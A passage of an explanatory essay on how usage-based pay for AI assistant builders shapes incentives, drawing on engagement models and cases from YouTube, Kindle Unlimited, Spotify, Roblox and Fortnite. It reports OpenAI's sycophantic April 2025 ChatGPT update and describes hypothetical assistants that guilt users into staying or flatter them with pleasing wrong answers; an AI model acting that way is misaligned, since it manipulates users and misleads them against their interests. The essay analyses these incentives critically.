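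Moreishness isn't always bad, because suspense can help make a story good. Suppose that a stronger pull also makes the replies more enjoyable, so that $x = 1.5 + 0.5\mu$. The user then gains most, about 6.5, when $\mu$ is 0.55 and a session lasts about 11 replies. Usage peaks when $\mu$ is about 0.9, at 19 or 20 replies, where the user's gain is again zero. Users would welcome some added suspense, but pay by usage would encourage the builder to add well past the level that is best for them.

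Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when the most-used content isn't the best, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The bookkeeping assistant could fail this way without flattering the user, by asking for the user's figures one at a time.

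The model describes feeds of posts and videos, where the next item can start without any action from the user. A chat user normally has to write something first, and that pause may give the user's thoughtful side a chance to stop. Poe lets builders offer ready-made replies to tap, which would shorten the pause. In an extension of the model, the user glances over several options and immediately takes one if it appeals to impulse. If each option has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does rises to 49% with three options. More options also make it more likely that one of them is good, so offering them doesn't necessarily exploit impulse.

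### Clickbait and quality together

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) gives a reason to expect that the assistants with the most hooks will also be the best, in which case users and reviewers couldn't avoid hooks just by avoiding bad assistants. In the paper's model, creators compete to have a platform recommend their work. Each chooses how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and into tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would still choose to consume.

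A creator who adds tricks therefore has to add quality too, or the user will leave. In one version of the model, a user's gain is quality plus a baseline, minus the amount of tricks divided by the user's tolerance for them. With a tolerance of 2 and a baseline of 1, a creator can use two units of tricks with no quality. Six units require two of quality, and ten require four. If users are alike and tricks cost the creator something, Immorlica and colleagues prove that content with more tricks never has lower quality. So a pirate with a superb plot could also be the one that makes users feel guilty for going to bed, because they put up with the guilt to get the plot.

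They looked for the same pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using an author's anger as the measure of the trick and the number of favorites as the measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.131 in the feed that Twitter ranked by engagement and 0.086 in the chronological one. Favorites are also a doubtful measure of quality, because readers may favorite a tweet only because they share its author's anger. The survey fits the theory but adds little support to it.

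In the model, if users are alike, making tricks more laborious lowers the average quality of what they consume. Creators still need the tricks to win, so they put more of their effort into them and less into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may do better to publish how they measure engagement, since creators otherwise waste effort finding out. Amazon listed the measures behind its Alexa payments but not their weights. But publishing isn't enough if users differ in how well they tolerate tricks, because quality can then be very low even when tricks take no effort.

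Users can also end up worse off than if the platform had recommended items at random. When the platform ranks by engagement, creators compete by adding tricks until users gain almost nothing, whereas random recommendations give creators no reason to add tricks, so users keep the baseline. This holds whenever users are alike and the baseline is positive, but with two kinds of user, either method can be better for users.

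These creators receive a fixed reward each time the platform shows their work, however long the user stays. The pressure in the model therefore comes only from the ranking, and a marketplace that ranks by engagement could create the same pressure without paying anyone. The model also assumes that users know what they will get and refuse a bad deal, whereas the guest in the party example keeps eating anyway.

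### Selection without intent

All of this can happen even if the builder doesn't want to exploit anyone. In the model of impulsive users, the platform tries to make its users happy and fails only because it treats use as proof that they are happy. A builder could make the same mistake just by keeping whatever changes increase use.

Suppose the pirate's builder writes ten greetings with no idea which is best. Their usefulness and their hooks vary independently, by about the same amount, along normal bell curves. The builder keeps the greeting that leads to the most messages. On average, the highest of ten such draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected changes in usefulness and hooks are

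$$\Delta q = \frac{1.54\,a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}, \qquad \Delta h = \frac{1.54\,b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

For the pirate, where $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the winner has 0.49 more usefulness than the average greeting and 1.46 more hooks. With the earlier values of $v = 1$ and $d = 2$, users lose about 2.4. For the bookkeeping assistant, the same procedure gives 1.49 more usefulness and 0.37 more hooks, and users gain about 0.7. As with a builder who planned every hook, users gain if $va$ is greater than $db$ and lose if it is smaller.

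A marketplace that ranks assistants by use selects in the same way, even if no builder tests anything. Payment strengthens the effect because the builders of the most-used assistants can afford to keep working on them, and newcomers copy what seems to earn money.

Before updating ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI compared versions of the update by giving them to different groups of users, a method known as an A/B test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, a version labeled "HH" became the favorite because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI released an update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged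 that the update was noticeably more sycophantic, and that it validated users' doubts and fueled their anger, although the test results had looked good.

OpenAI wasn't paying outside builders in this case. It also had a team whose job was to notice the problem, which a hobbyist with a usage dashboard usually lacks.

### The race for a fixed pool

A payout pool adds pressure from other builders. Suppose 100 builders share $10,000 a month and each assistant gets 10,000 messages, so each builder receives $100. Suppose also that a hook would raise an assistant's use by half.

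| What the builders do | A builder with the hook | A builder without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the hook | – | $100 |
| One builder uses it | $149 | $99.50 |
| All but one use it | about $100 | $67 |
| Everybody uses it | $100 | – |

A builder who starts using the hook gains $49 if nobody else has it and $33 if everybody else does. If adding it takes less than $33 worth of work, every builder is better off using it whatever the others do. Once they all use it, each earns $100 again, minus the cost of the work. Total use has risen by half, and so has the platform's inference bill if each reply costs the same as before.

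Unlike an ordinary fee, the pool reduces the income of a builder who refuses to use the hook. At a fee of one cent per message, that builder still earns $100, and the hook would always add $50. The pool rewards the hook no more than the fee does, but the builder who refuses it loses a third of the income while doing the same work for the same users. A hobbyist might accept that, but someone who pays rent with the money will find it harder.

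The race can also benefit users. If builders compete to give more accurate bookkeeping advice, users get better assistants and the platform still pays $10,000. The pool gives builders a stronger incentive to do whatever raises usage most easily.

### When a quick answer earns more

The best argument for usage pay is that people come back to things that help them, but usage can also rise when a product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Microsoft experiment in which a bug made the company's search engine, Bing, show very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. A team that judged the experiment by those two numbers would have kept the bug, even though they rose because people had to search again to find what they needed and the advertisements looked better beside bad results.

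Kohavi and colleagues dealt with this by splitting monthly use into three factors. For an assistant, these would be

$$\text{messages} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{visits}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{messages}}{\text{visit}}.$$

They recommended raising the number of visits per user, because satisfied people come back, and lowering queries per visit, as long as people still finish what they came to do. Kohavi, Tang and Xu write in *Introduction and Motivation* that Bing came to weigh revenue against visits per user and other measures of users' experience.

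Pay by message depends on the number of users, how many problems each user brings, and how many messages each problem takes, so a quick assistant can earn more than a slow one. Suppose one bookkeeping assistant solves a problem in two messages, and each user brings it 12 problems a month. A rival takes six messages, and its users get tired of it after three problems. The quick assistant gets 24 messages per user and the slow one gets 18. With 1,000 users each and a fee of half a cent per message, the quick one earns $120 and the slow one $90. With equal numbers of users, the quick assistant earns more only if each user brings it more than three times as many problems, because each problem takes a third as many messages.

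The reward for being quick often comes later, from users who stay. Suppose each user brings their assistant five problems a month until they leave. The quick assistant keeps 95% of its users from one month to the next, and the slow one keeps 80%. The average user then stays with the quick assistant for 20 months and sends 200 messages, compared with 5 months and 150 messages for the slow one. But in the first three months, the slow assistant collects 73 messages per original user and the quick one 29. The quick one's total doesn't catch up until the 27th month. A builder who compares versions over a week would choose the slow assistant, as would one in a three-month promotion like Melting's.

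The risk also depends on who owns the assistant's reputation. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that strong pay for immediate output is less dangerous when the worker also owns the asset that careless work would damage. A builder with a recognized name and several assistants loses future income by annoying users today, while one who can relist the same pirate assistant under a new name next month loses little.

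The argument also relies on people returning because they were helped. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) builds this assumption into a model in which visits become more frequent when the content is useful enough and eventually stop when it regularly isn't. The HH episode counts against the assumption as a general rule, since the sycophantic version did better on return visits. A few months after that episode, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) described less time in the product as often "a sign it worked", but still treated daily, weekly and monthly returns as evidence of usefulness. Returns are better evidence than session length for an assistant that does a task. But the pirate has no task to finish, and a user who comes back every night may be delighted or may be trying to stop.

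### When usage is a fair measure of value

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that choosing the most-used content is nearly as good for users as choosing the best, provided that no content is very moreish and that all of it has about the same value per item. Suppose that no assistant's moreishness exceeds 0.05, that the value of a reply is always within 0.05 of 1.5, and that the best assistant holds users for 10 replies. A user who picks the most-used assistant then loses at most about 1.1 out of a possible gain of around 5. Nearly all of that loss comes from the small differences in value, which add up over every reply. So removing very moreish assistants wouldn't make usage a good measure if the remaining ones differed much in how well they answered.

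Users also have to be able to recognize a good answer. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can see at once whether it works, and will stop using an assistant whose formulas fail. But someone who asks whether a family holiday is a business expense may not find out that the answer was wrong until a tax inspector objects, and until then a pleasing wrong answer brings them back just as effectively as a correct one. In the small model, $a$ is high for the formula and low for the tax advice, even though accuracy is valuable in both.

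Users also need another assistant to switch to, and little reason to stay other than the quality of the help. Leaving a spreadsheet tool is easier than leaving a character after a year of shared history. And the payments have to last long enough, or the builder has to care enough about the future, for losing users to cost more than long sessions bring in.

A platform can partly check whether these conditions hold by counting active users as well as messages. In the model of impulsive users, content that hooks people leads some to decide not to open the app, while those who still open it stay longer. A rise in messages per user alongside a fall in active users would therefore be a warning, whereas a better assistant should raise both. The check would miss people who dislike how much they use an assistant but don't manage to quit.

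## What happened when video makers, writers and musicians were paid by attention?

Bloggers, video makers and authors earned money from attention long before the builders of AI assistants did. Some platforms changed their rules so suddenly that researchers could compare people's work before and after. This evidence applies to assistants only by analogy, and it can be hard to interpret. Platforms that pay for attention usually recommend popular work too, so someone who changes their work may want the money, the recommendation or both.

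### YouTube's changing measures

YouTube pays video makers part of the revenue from advertisements on their videos. It also recommends videos, and until 2012 it favored those that attracted clicks. According to YouTube's September 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, this rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. In a later account, YouTube gives the example of someone who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps finding videos of people talking about it in their bedrooms.

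In 2012 YouTube began to favor watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. It did this first for suggested videos and later for search results, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. A video did well if it led to a longer visit, so the minutes a viewer spent on the next video counted too.

Some makers had shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told makers that neither tactic would reliably work, because it was measuring the whole visit and viewers may give up on a long video, such as a comedy sketch that drags on. YouTube didn't say how many makers had tried either tactic.

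YouTube says the change immediately reduced views by 20%. In 2012 it also said total viewing time had risen at once, but Softpedia reported that it had fallen. By Softpedia's figures, people watched an average of 3.95 minutes of each video, up from 3.39 in January. If they watched 20% fewer videos, total viewing time would have fallen by about 7%, although the two figures may not cover the same months. Viewing time later grew by 50% a year, according to figures YouTube gave Business Insider.

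Critics inside and outside YouTube said that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, Fortune (2019) reported. YouTube also came to see that people sometimes regretted the time they had spent watching. It now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued" only if they give it four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts how everyone else would have answered, and YouTube tests the predictions on ratings it left out of the training. In 2021 Cristos Goodrow of YouTube told video makers that satisfaction mattered most for recommendations after "responsibility", according to Tubefilter (2021).

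YouTube's own data give some reason to doubt that watch time favors the worst material. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with not demoting them. A video maker who looked only at the first few days of a sensational video's traffic could easily have concluded that watch time does favor such material.

Outside evidence on the newer system varies in quality. Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported 3,362 videos they regretted watching, and 71% of the reports were about videos YouTube had recommended. But recommendations account for a large part of viewing on YouTube, so they would lead to many of the regrets even if the recommended videos were no worse than the rest.

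These changes affected recommendations but not the method of payment, so they are better evidence of what makers do to be seen than of what they do for money. Separating the two would be hard even in a study of videos from before and after the 2012 change, because YouTube removed almost all the barriers to joining its payment program in the same year (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023, *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*).

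### A way to show more advertisements

An editing tool that YouTube introduced in November 2015 comes closer to isolating the effect of pay. At the time, YouTube allowed one advertising break in videos shorter than ten minutes and any number in longer ones. Few makers knew this until the tool displayed the option prominently. In *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, Kerkhof (2021) studied what makers did once they discovered that longer videos could earn more.

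Kerkhof compared makers by the typical length of their videos before the tool appeared. Someone who usually made nine-minute videos could reach ten minutes more easily than someone who usually made four-minute ones, and neither had chosen their usual length because of the rule. Comparing makers who lengthened their videos with those who didn't would be misleading, because the first group may have cared more about money all along.

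The main analysis covers 10,599 German channels that carried advertisements and whose typical video had been shorter than ten minutes. Their videos date from January 2013 to January 2017. Kerkhof called a video "mainstream" if at least one of its keywords was among the top 1% by views in its category that month. About 45% of the videos met this definition.

Each extra minute of earlier video length made a channel 2.9 percentage points more likely to start posting noticeably more videos of ten to fourteen minutes. It also made the channel's videos 0.6 points less likely to be mainstream. If the extra minute affected the subject only by making it easier to pass the ten-minute mark, then the effect of passing it is

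$$\frac{-0.6}{2.9} \approx -0.21,$$

a fall of about 20 percentage points. The method gives this figure only for the kind of maker whom closeness to ten minutes could sway, and not for those who would have lengthened their videos anyway or never.

Makers who gained the option also uploaded about two more videos a month, an increase of nearly half. Only channels with at least 1,000 subscribers changed their subjects, perhaps because smaller ones had little to gain. Kerkhof found almost no change in subject on channels without advertisements, so the new tool alone is unlikely to explain the result. Comments on the channels that gained the option also came from a smaller group of people, a sign of a more loyal audience.

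The effect on quality is less clear. The share of positive ratings fell by four percentage points, from 91%, but views per video rose by an estimated 20% or more. Ratings may have fallen because viewers disliked the extra advertisements rather than the videos. Views may have risen because YouTube, which takes a share of advertising revenue, recommended the videos with more advertisements, in which case the extra views would be weak evidence of quality.

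Kerkhof couldn't count the advertisements in every video, so the study measured the effect of being free to add them. In a sample of 500 channels, the average number of advertising breaks in videos of at least ten minutes rose from 0.86 to 1.04. That increase is small compared with the 20-point change in subject matter, although the average includes many video makers who changed nothing.

### Why bloggers moved the other way

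In Sun and Zhu's study of Chinese bloggers, three topics accounted for about half of the shift toward popular subjects: the stock market, celebrities and salacious material. Moderately popular bloggers changed the most, and the effect lasted throughout the study.

Kerkhof suggests that the two groups differed because their advertisements did. The blogs carried a small pop-up window that vanished within two or three seconds, so readers gave up almost nothing. Viewers give up more when a video has an advertising break. If a maker adds three breaks to a video about a popular phone, viewers can switch to one of many similar videos, but the maker of the only channel about restoring old tractors can add breaks with less risk of losing viewers.

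This distinction matters for assistants because marketplaces charge users in different ways. Under a flat subscription, a builder paid by usage gains by appealing to as many people as possible, much as the bloggers did. Builders who set a price per message, as they can on Poe, have more reason to make something without close rivals. That could be a useful specialist tool, such as a bookkeeping assistant for dentists, or a pirate character whose regular users have grown too attached to it to try another.

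### What happened when the money stopped

In February 2018, after advertisers had objected to appearing beside hateful videos, YouTube raised the requirements for its payment program. A channel now needed 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous year. YouTube removed channels already in the program that fell short, even if nothing was wrong with their videos.

Abou El-Komboz and colleagues compared German video makers just below the subscriber limit with those just above it. The two groups had behaved alike before the change. Over the next six months, the makers who had lost their place uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month than the others (the sample average was 3.2). They also used 25 fewer different keywords a month (the average was 42), so they covered a narrower range of subjects. Their share of positive ratings was nearly five percentage points lower, although this result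 is only weakly significant.

So payment seems to have supported the makers' effort, variety and perhaps quality. But according to YouTube, 90% of the makers who lost their place had earned less than $2.50 in the previous month. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues suspect that losing the status of a YouTube "partner" also discouraged makers, particularly since experienced ones cut their uploads most. A hobbyist who earns a few dollars from an assistant may likewise care about the payment as a sign that the marketplace values the work.

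The sample is small, with 484 makers, and it leaves out those who had quit YouTube by late 2020. The study also can't rule out an effect of ranking. YouTube then ran advertisements only on partners' videos, so it had less financial reason to recommend anyone else's, and makers may have posted less because fewer people were watching.

### Paying authors by the page

Kindle Unlimited is Amazon's book subscription, which cost $9.99 a month in 2018. At first, Amazon paid authors the same fee each time a subscriber borrowed a book and read more than 10% of it (Fortune, 2015). On July 1, 2015, it began dividing a monthly fund among authors according to how many pages subscribers read. Amazon said authors had asked for payments that better reflected a book's length and how much of it customers read (announcement reproduced by BroadwayWorld).

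By 2018 an author could earn about $14 from a 3,000-page book, according to Axios' *How romance writers hijacked Amazon’s Kindle Unlimited* (2018). That is roughly 0.47 cents per page, which the table compares with an invented flat fee of $1.40 per borrowed book.

| What the reader does | Flat fee | Pay per page |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes a 30-page story | $1.40 | $0.14 |
| Finishes a 300-page novel | $1.40 | $1.40 |
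| Gives up on the novel at page 60 | $1.40 | $0.28 |
| Jumps to the end of a 3,000-page file | $1.40 | $14.00 |

Under the flat fee, the 30-page story earned as much as the novel, and it did so once the reader got just past page three. An author could earn more by splitting a novel into ten short books. The new rule removed this advantage and paid less for books that people abandoned. The Authors Guild predicted in *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* that writers of longer works would gain if readers finished them, while whole classes of other authors could lose much of their income.

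The practice in the last row of the table was possible because Amazon's devices recorded the furthest page a reader had reached, not whether they had read the pages before it, as Schneier's *Amazon Unlimited Fraud* explains. Some authors therefore moved the table of contents to the back of the book. Others put dozens of translations of the same book into one file, so that many readers had to skip hundreds of pages to reach their own language, according to Techdirt's *Amazon Alters Publishing Rules To Deter Kindle Unlimited Scammers*. Large type and wide spacing added pages too.

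The best-known trick was "book stuffing", or filling a file with extra material. GeekWire describes a 2018 case in which the novel named on the cover made up less than 20% of the file, and most of the rest was other novels by the same author. The table of contents pointed readers to a free book offer on the last page, so a single tap could earn the author credit for the whole file.

Amazon changed its publishing rules in April 2016 to deter such schemes, but book stuffing continued. David Gaughran, a novelist and blogger who is one of the campaigners, says in *Kindle Unlimited* that Amazon finally acted in June 2018, after authors had long been sending it reports and then turned to the press. Amazon had little direct financial reason to hurry, because it fixed the size of the fund each month and the money for a stuffed book came from other authors. At the rates in the table, one reader jumping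 to the end of a full-length stuffed file generated as large a payment from the fund as ten readers finishing an ordinary novel.

Kindle Unlimited is the clearest case of people changing their work to suit a payment formula. Stuffing a file earned nothing extra under the old rule, but under the new one a stuffed file could earn up to ten times as much as a normal novel. Ranking mattered too, because some of the same people also manipulated Amazon's rankings and Amazon paid bonuses for the most-read titles, but neither explains why anyone would hide the table of contents at the back. The evidence is mostly individual cases, so it doesn't show what proportion of authors cheated, or whether honest authors wrote longer or better novels because of the change.

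### Songs and the 30-second stream

Spotify pays for music mainly according to each track's share of streams, and it counts a stream once someone has listened for 30 seconds. In an hour, a listener can play 20 three-minute songs or 30 two-minute ones. If each stream pays the same, the artist with the shorter songs earns 50% more from that hour. Making a three-minute song longer earns a musician nothing extra unless it leads people to play the song again, whereas Kindle authors gain by adding pages.

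Some people have exploited the threshold openly. In 2014 the band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of silent tracks that each lasted just over 30 seconds, and asked fans to play it while they slept. Uploaders also cut recordings of rain and white noise into very short tracks. In 2023 Spotify announced that such recordings would have to last at least two minutes to earn royalties.

Ordinary pop songs have also become shorter during the streaming era, but payment is only one possible reason. Many hits of the early 1960s were even shorter, and short-video apps such as TikTok have given musicians another reason to reach the chorus quickly. Spotify's recommendations would also help short songs if they favor songs that people don't skip. Noise recordings are better evidence of the effect of pay, because cutting the sound of rain into pieces doesn't benefit listeners.

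A marketplace that paid builders of assistants for each new conversation would encourage them to keep conversations short and numerous, as Spotify's rule does with songs. If it paid by the minute, builders would have a reason to make each conversation longer.

### X and Meta pay for posts

X, formerly Twitter, began sharing revenue with people who post there in July 2023. To qualify, they needed a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and five million impressions over three months, according to Digiday's *X creates a new revenue model for creators*. An impression is one showing of a post to one person. X made its first payments that August, and some people reported receiving thousands of dollars (Digiday's *X is trying to entice content creators and former followers back*).

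The scheme paid people whether they wrote something new, copied someone else's post or set out to make readers angry. On September 8, 2026, X replaced it with the Original Content Rewards Program, which pays only for impressions of original posts. X defines these as posts that reflect the writer's "own voice, perspective, expertise, or creativity", and it accepts other people's material if the writer meaningfully transforms it, according to Tubefilter's *X replaces revenue sharing model with new program centered around original content* (2026). Influencer Marketing Hub's *X Is Turning Creator Monetization Into an Originality Test* lists copied posts, automated content, low-value reactions and requests for likes or replies among the content X excludes.

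The new rules address copying more directly than anger, since an original post that insults someone can still get impressions. X wouldn't tell Digiday what kind of content it was trying to discourage. Digiday also mentions a study that found X's ranking was optimized for engagement. If people respond more to angry posts, the ranking will show those posts more often and their authors will earn more.

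A video by the YouTube star MrBeast shows how hard it is to separate the effects of ranking and pay on X. It received more than 156 million impressions in a week and earned over $263,000, or about $1.70 per thousand impressions. MrBeast and others suspected X of showing it to more people as undisclosed advertising, The Information reported. The video's style may therefore have had little to do with its success, even if others copied it hoping to earn as much.

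Meta also paid bonuses to invited creators of Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, based on how often people played them. It paused the program in 2023. Meta was promoting Reels heavily in both apps during the program, so a change in the videos wouldn't by itself show what the bonuses had done.

### How conversations differ from videos and books

Everyone who opens a video or a book gets the same one, so its maker has to decide whom to please. That is why the creators in the YouTube and Sina studies had to choose between popular and niche subjects. An assistant can give each user a different answer, so it can please people who want opposite things. If two business partners are arguing about money, for example, a bookkeeping assistant can tell each of them that they are right. The studies are therefore better evidence that people respond to payment than of how payment would change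 an assistant.

An assistant can also respond to signs that someone is losing interest. A Kindle author has to pad a book before anyone reads it, and a video maker can't shorten an overlong sketch for one bored viewer. The pirate assistant gets a new message at every turn, so it can offer a treasure map to a user who says it's getting late and say goodnight to another who seems annoyed.

But crude padding will probably work less well in a chat, because the user usually has to write something before each reply. One tap by a reader could credit an author with thousands of pages, and a video keeps playing while its viewer does the dishes. So builders have more reason to make people want to reply.

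Builders also have less control over the result than authors do, because the model may not follow an instruction to flatter people, or may flatter them without being told to. But a new instruction applies to every later conversation, including those with existing users, while a YouTube video maker who learns a new trick usually has to make another video to use it.

Satisfaction surveys like YouTube's would be harder to use for assistants. Thousands of people may watch the same video, so some viewers' ratings help predict how others will feel about it, but a private conversation has only one user. A marketplace could average the ratings from all of an assistant's conversations, but the average could be 4.5 stars even if the assistant had badly harmed a few people.

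The surveys would probably also catch compulsive use more easily than sycophancy. People who stayed up too late with the pirate may say the next day that they regret it. But someone whose bookkeeping assistant wrongly says that a family holiday is a business expense may give it five stars. YouTube acknowledges the same problem with videos that claim the Earth is flat, which some viewers report being very satisfied with. So it also has human evaluators judge the accuracy of such videos, and trains software to apply their judgments across the site.

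## What do app stores and game platforms show?

Apple's and Google's app stores don't pay developers for usage, but many developers still design their apps to keep people using them. Roblox and Fortnite, which host games made by outside developers, do pay those developers partly for engagement, so they are the closest large parallels to an agent marketplace. As with video makers, though, the evidence is mostly by analogy.

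### How apps earn money from time

The developer of a phone app can charge for the app, sell extras inside it, charge a subscription or show advertisements. A game that sells for $3 earns $3 whether the buyer plays for ten minutes or a year, but advertising income grows with use. Suppose a free game shows an advertisement every five minutes and earns $5 per thousand showings. Someone who plays for half an hour a day brings in 90 cents a month, and someone who plays for an hour a day brings in $1.80.

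Sales inside an app also reward use, because every visit is another chance to sell something, but the link between use and revenue is less exact. A subscription earns nothing extra from a longer session, but someone who uses the app every day is probably less likely to cancel.

Advertising can affect a game's design as well as its length. Roblox's *More Creators Can Now Use Rewarded Video Ads* (2025) describes 6-to-30-second video ads that players choose to watch in return for something like an extra life. A developer who uses them has a reason to make players run out of lives more often.

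### Manipulative design in children's apps

Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children*, studied 160 American children aged three to five who had their own phone or tablet. They took up to three of the apps each child used longest, for a total of 133 different apps. Two adults played each app for 10 to 15 minutes and recorded which of 11 manipulative features it contained. Eight of the features were ways to prolong play or encourage purchases, and the other three involved advertisements.

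| Feature | Apps using it to prolong play | Apps using it to encourage purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a character | 25% | 19% |
| Invented time pressure | 17% | 11% |
| Obstacles to leaving or declining | 46% | 37% |
| Lures such as trophies and daily gifts | 45% | 46% |
| Any of these | 65% | 56% |

Only 26 of the apps had none of the 11 features. A quarter of the apps used a character to keep children playing, but 71% of the children had at least one such app among their favorites. In *My Talking Tom 2*, for example, the title character tells an idle player, "You're making me want to go to sleep." *Blockcraft 3D* notifies players that people are protesting their absence. The pirate captain uses the same technique when it pleads not to be left alone.

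The 109 free apps had a median of three manipulative features and the 24 paid apps had a median of one. The gap was clearest for features that encourage purchases and smaller for those that prolong play. This is a correlation, and free and paid apps may differ in other ways, such as who makes them. The definition of "manipulative" also somewhat favors paid apps. Radesky and colleagues counted a design as manipulative if it was unsuitable for the child's age or limited the child's choices in order to make money, and developers have less money left to make from an app that has already been paid for.

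The study can't show that these features made children play longer. It covered only the apps that children used most, so it probably overestimates how common the features are in children's apps generally.

### How much use comes from self-control problems

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) investigated how much of the extra time people would rather have spent elsewhere, which counting features can't show. It used a randomized experiment on adults' phone use. In one part, the researchers temporarily paid people to use social media less. Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming.

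In another part, people could set limits on their own future screen time, and this substantially reduced their use. Someone who always stops when they mean to has no reason to set a limit, so the reduction suggests that many people expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

The limits people set for themselves probably understate the problem, because someone who doesn't realize they have a self-control problem won't set a strict limit. Allcott and colleagues found signs that people were partly unaware of these problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. So they fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

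The experiment assigned the payments and the limits at random, so their measured effects are causal. The 31% figure is less certain because it also depends on the model. It is close to the share in the earlier example of a pirate with some pull to continue, where 4 of the 14 replies were unwanted. The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem comes from deliberate design, and people can also struggle to put down things that weren't designed to be hard to leave.

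### Fortnite's payout pool

Epic Games lets outside developers publish their own games, called islands, inside its video game Fortnite. According to Epic's *Engagement Payout in Fortnite Creative*, the company puts 40% of the net revenue from Fortnite's Item Shop and most other real-money purchases into a monthly pool. Epic divides the pool among all islands, including its own, based on their engagement.

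Epic introduced the pool in 2023. PC Gamer's *Epic will share 40% of Item Shop revenues with Fortnite island creators* reported that it appealed partly because developers would no longer need clever ways to make players buy things. Epic also argued that players who enjoy islands tend to spend more in the shop. Even if they do, the islands may not cause the spending, since Fortnite's keenest fans probably both play and buy more.

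Epic Games' formula for paying *Fortnite* island creators has changed several times. At first it measured islands' popularity and how well they kept players coming back. Epic soon added time played and temporarily gave the original measures less weight, according to its *Fortnite Engagement Payout Update*. In November 2023 Epic began giving extra credit for time players spent on an island within a week of buying something in the shop.

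The largest recent change came in November 2025, when Epic began giving developers 75% of what a player contributes to the pool over six months if the player is new or returning after more than six months away. Suppose a new player's purchases bring in $50 after fees. If 40% of that goes to the pool, the player contributes $20 and the developer who attracted them gets $15.

If the player found their first island through Fortnite's recommendations, Epic splits the $15 among the islands they played that day, in proportion to time. If they spent 30 minutes on one island and 10 on another, the first gets $11.25 and the second gets $3.75. A newcomer's first few minutes can therefore earn an island far more than the same minutes would a month later. Developers replying to Epic Games' *Updated Engagement Payout Formula with User Acquisition Rewards* objected that islands near the top of the recommendations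 would collect this money simply because of their placement.

### Roblox's ten-minute payment

Until 2025 Roblox also paid developers for playing time, but only for time spent by Premium subscribers, according to TechYes. On July 24, 2025, it began paying for days of use instead. According to Roblox's *Creator Rewards*, a developer earns 5 Robux, the platform's currency, for each day a player spends at least ten minutes in a game. The player must have spent at least $9.99 on Roblox in the previous 60 days, and only the first three games they play for that long each day count.

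The developer earns nothing for further minutes. The table compares this rule with an invented fee of half a Robux per minute, using the example of a qualifying player who spends 200 minutes on one game in a month.

| How the player spends the 200 minutes | Roblox's payment | Fee per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes on each of 20 days | 100 Robux | 100 Robux |
| 20 minutes on each of 10 days | 50 Robux | 100 Robux |
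| 200 minutes on one day | 5 Robux | 100 Robux |
| 8 minutes on each of 25 days | 0 Robux | 100 Robux |

If a marketplace used Roblox's rule for assistants, the pirate's builder would still gain by making a user feel guilty about missing a day, though not by keeping the user up until midnight. The rule also gives a developer whose players usually leave after eight minutes a strong reason to hold them for two more, perhaps by promising a gift at minute ten.

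Roblox said it had considered paying only the first game of the day, but that this would have favored the top games too heavily. Roblox's *Introducing Creator Rewards* says the company expected games outside the top 10,000 to gain the most in percentage terms. Like Epic, Roblox also pays for new and returning players. The developer gets 35% of such a player's first $100 of purchases within 60 days, up to $35 per player.

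### Bots, idle players and copied games

A developer can raise recorded use without improving the game. In October 2025 Epic sued two men, alleging they had created more than 20,000 bot accounts to play on their own Fortnite islands. Epic said the bots made up 90% of the islands' visitors and earned the men tens of thousands of dollars that would otherwise have gone to other developers (Carpenter, 2025, *Epic Games Suing Two Fortnite Island Makers Over Inflated 'Bot' Engagement*).

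The next month, Epic stopped counting engagement from players who had never bought anything. If each of 20,000 bots had to make a $5 purchase, the purchases would cost $100,000, probably more than the alleged scheme earned. But developers also lose income from real players who never buy anything. One developer in Latin America complained on Epic's forum that many people in the region play every day but rarely buy anything.

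Other developers attracted players who were barely playing. Epic Games' *Action Required* describes islands whose titles and pictures used terms such as "AFK" (away from keyboard) to suggest that players could earn impossible amounts of experience points. Epic ordered developers to remove these claims and threatened to cut their income or suspend them.

In spring 2025 Epic also began disconnecting idle players. Developers on its forum said the limit was first 15 minutes and then 30. Epic Games' *35.00 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* lists a temporary limit of 60 minutes, because the system had trouble recognizing players who were watching full-screen video.

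In *Feedback on 15-Minute AFK Disconnection in UEFN*, Team Shock Maps (2025) objected that idle play was a normal part of its game, Pet Heroes Adventure, in which players slowly collect pets. Some of its most loyal players left the game running while they did chores. Another participant wrote that Epic had "strongly incentivized" games with long engagement, and that this had led to a fast rise in idle games. Others pointed out that a rubber band around the controller might defeat the timer. These are the opinions of developers, many of whom had an interest in the outcome, but they link idle games to the way Epic pays.

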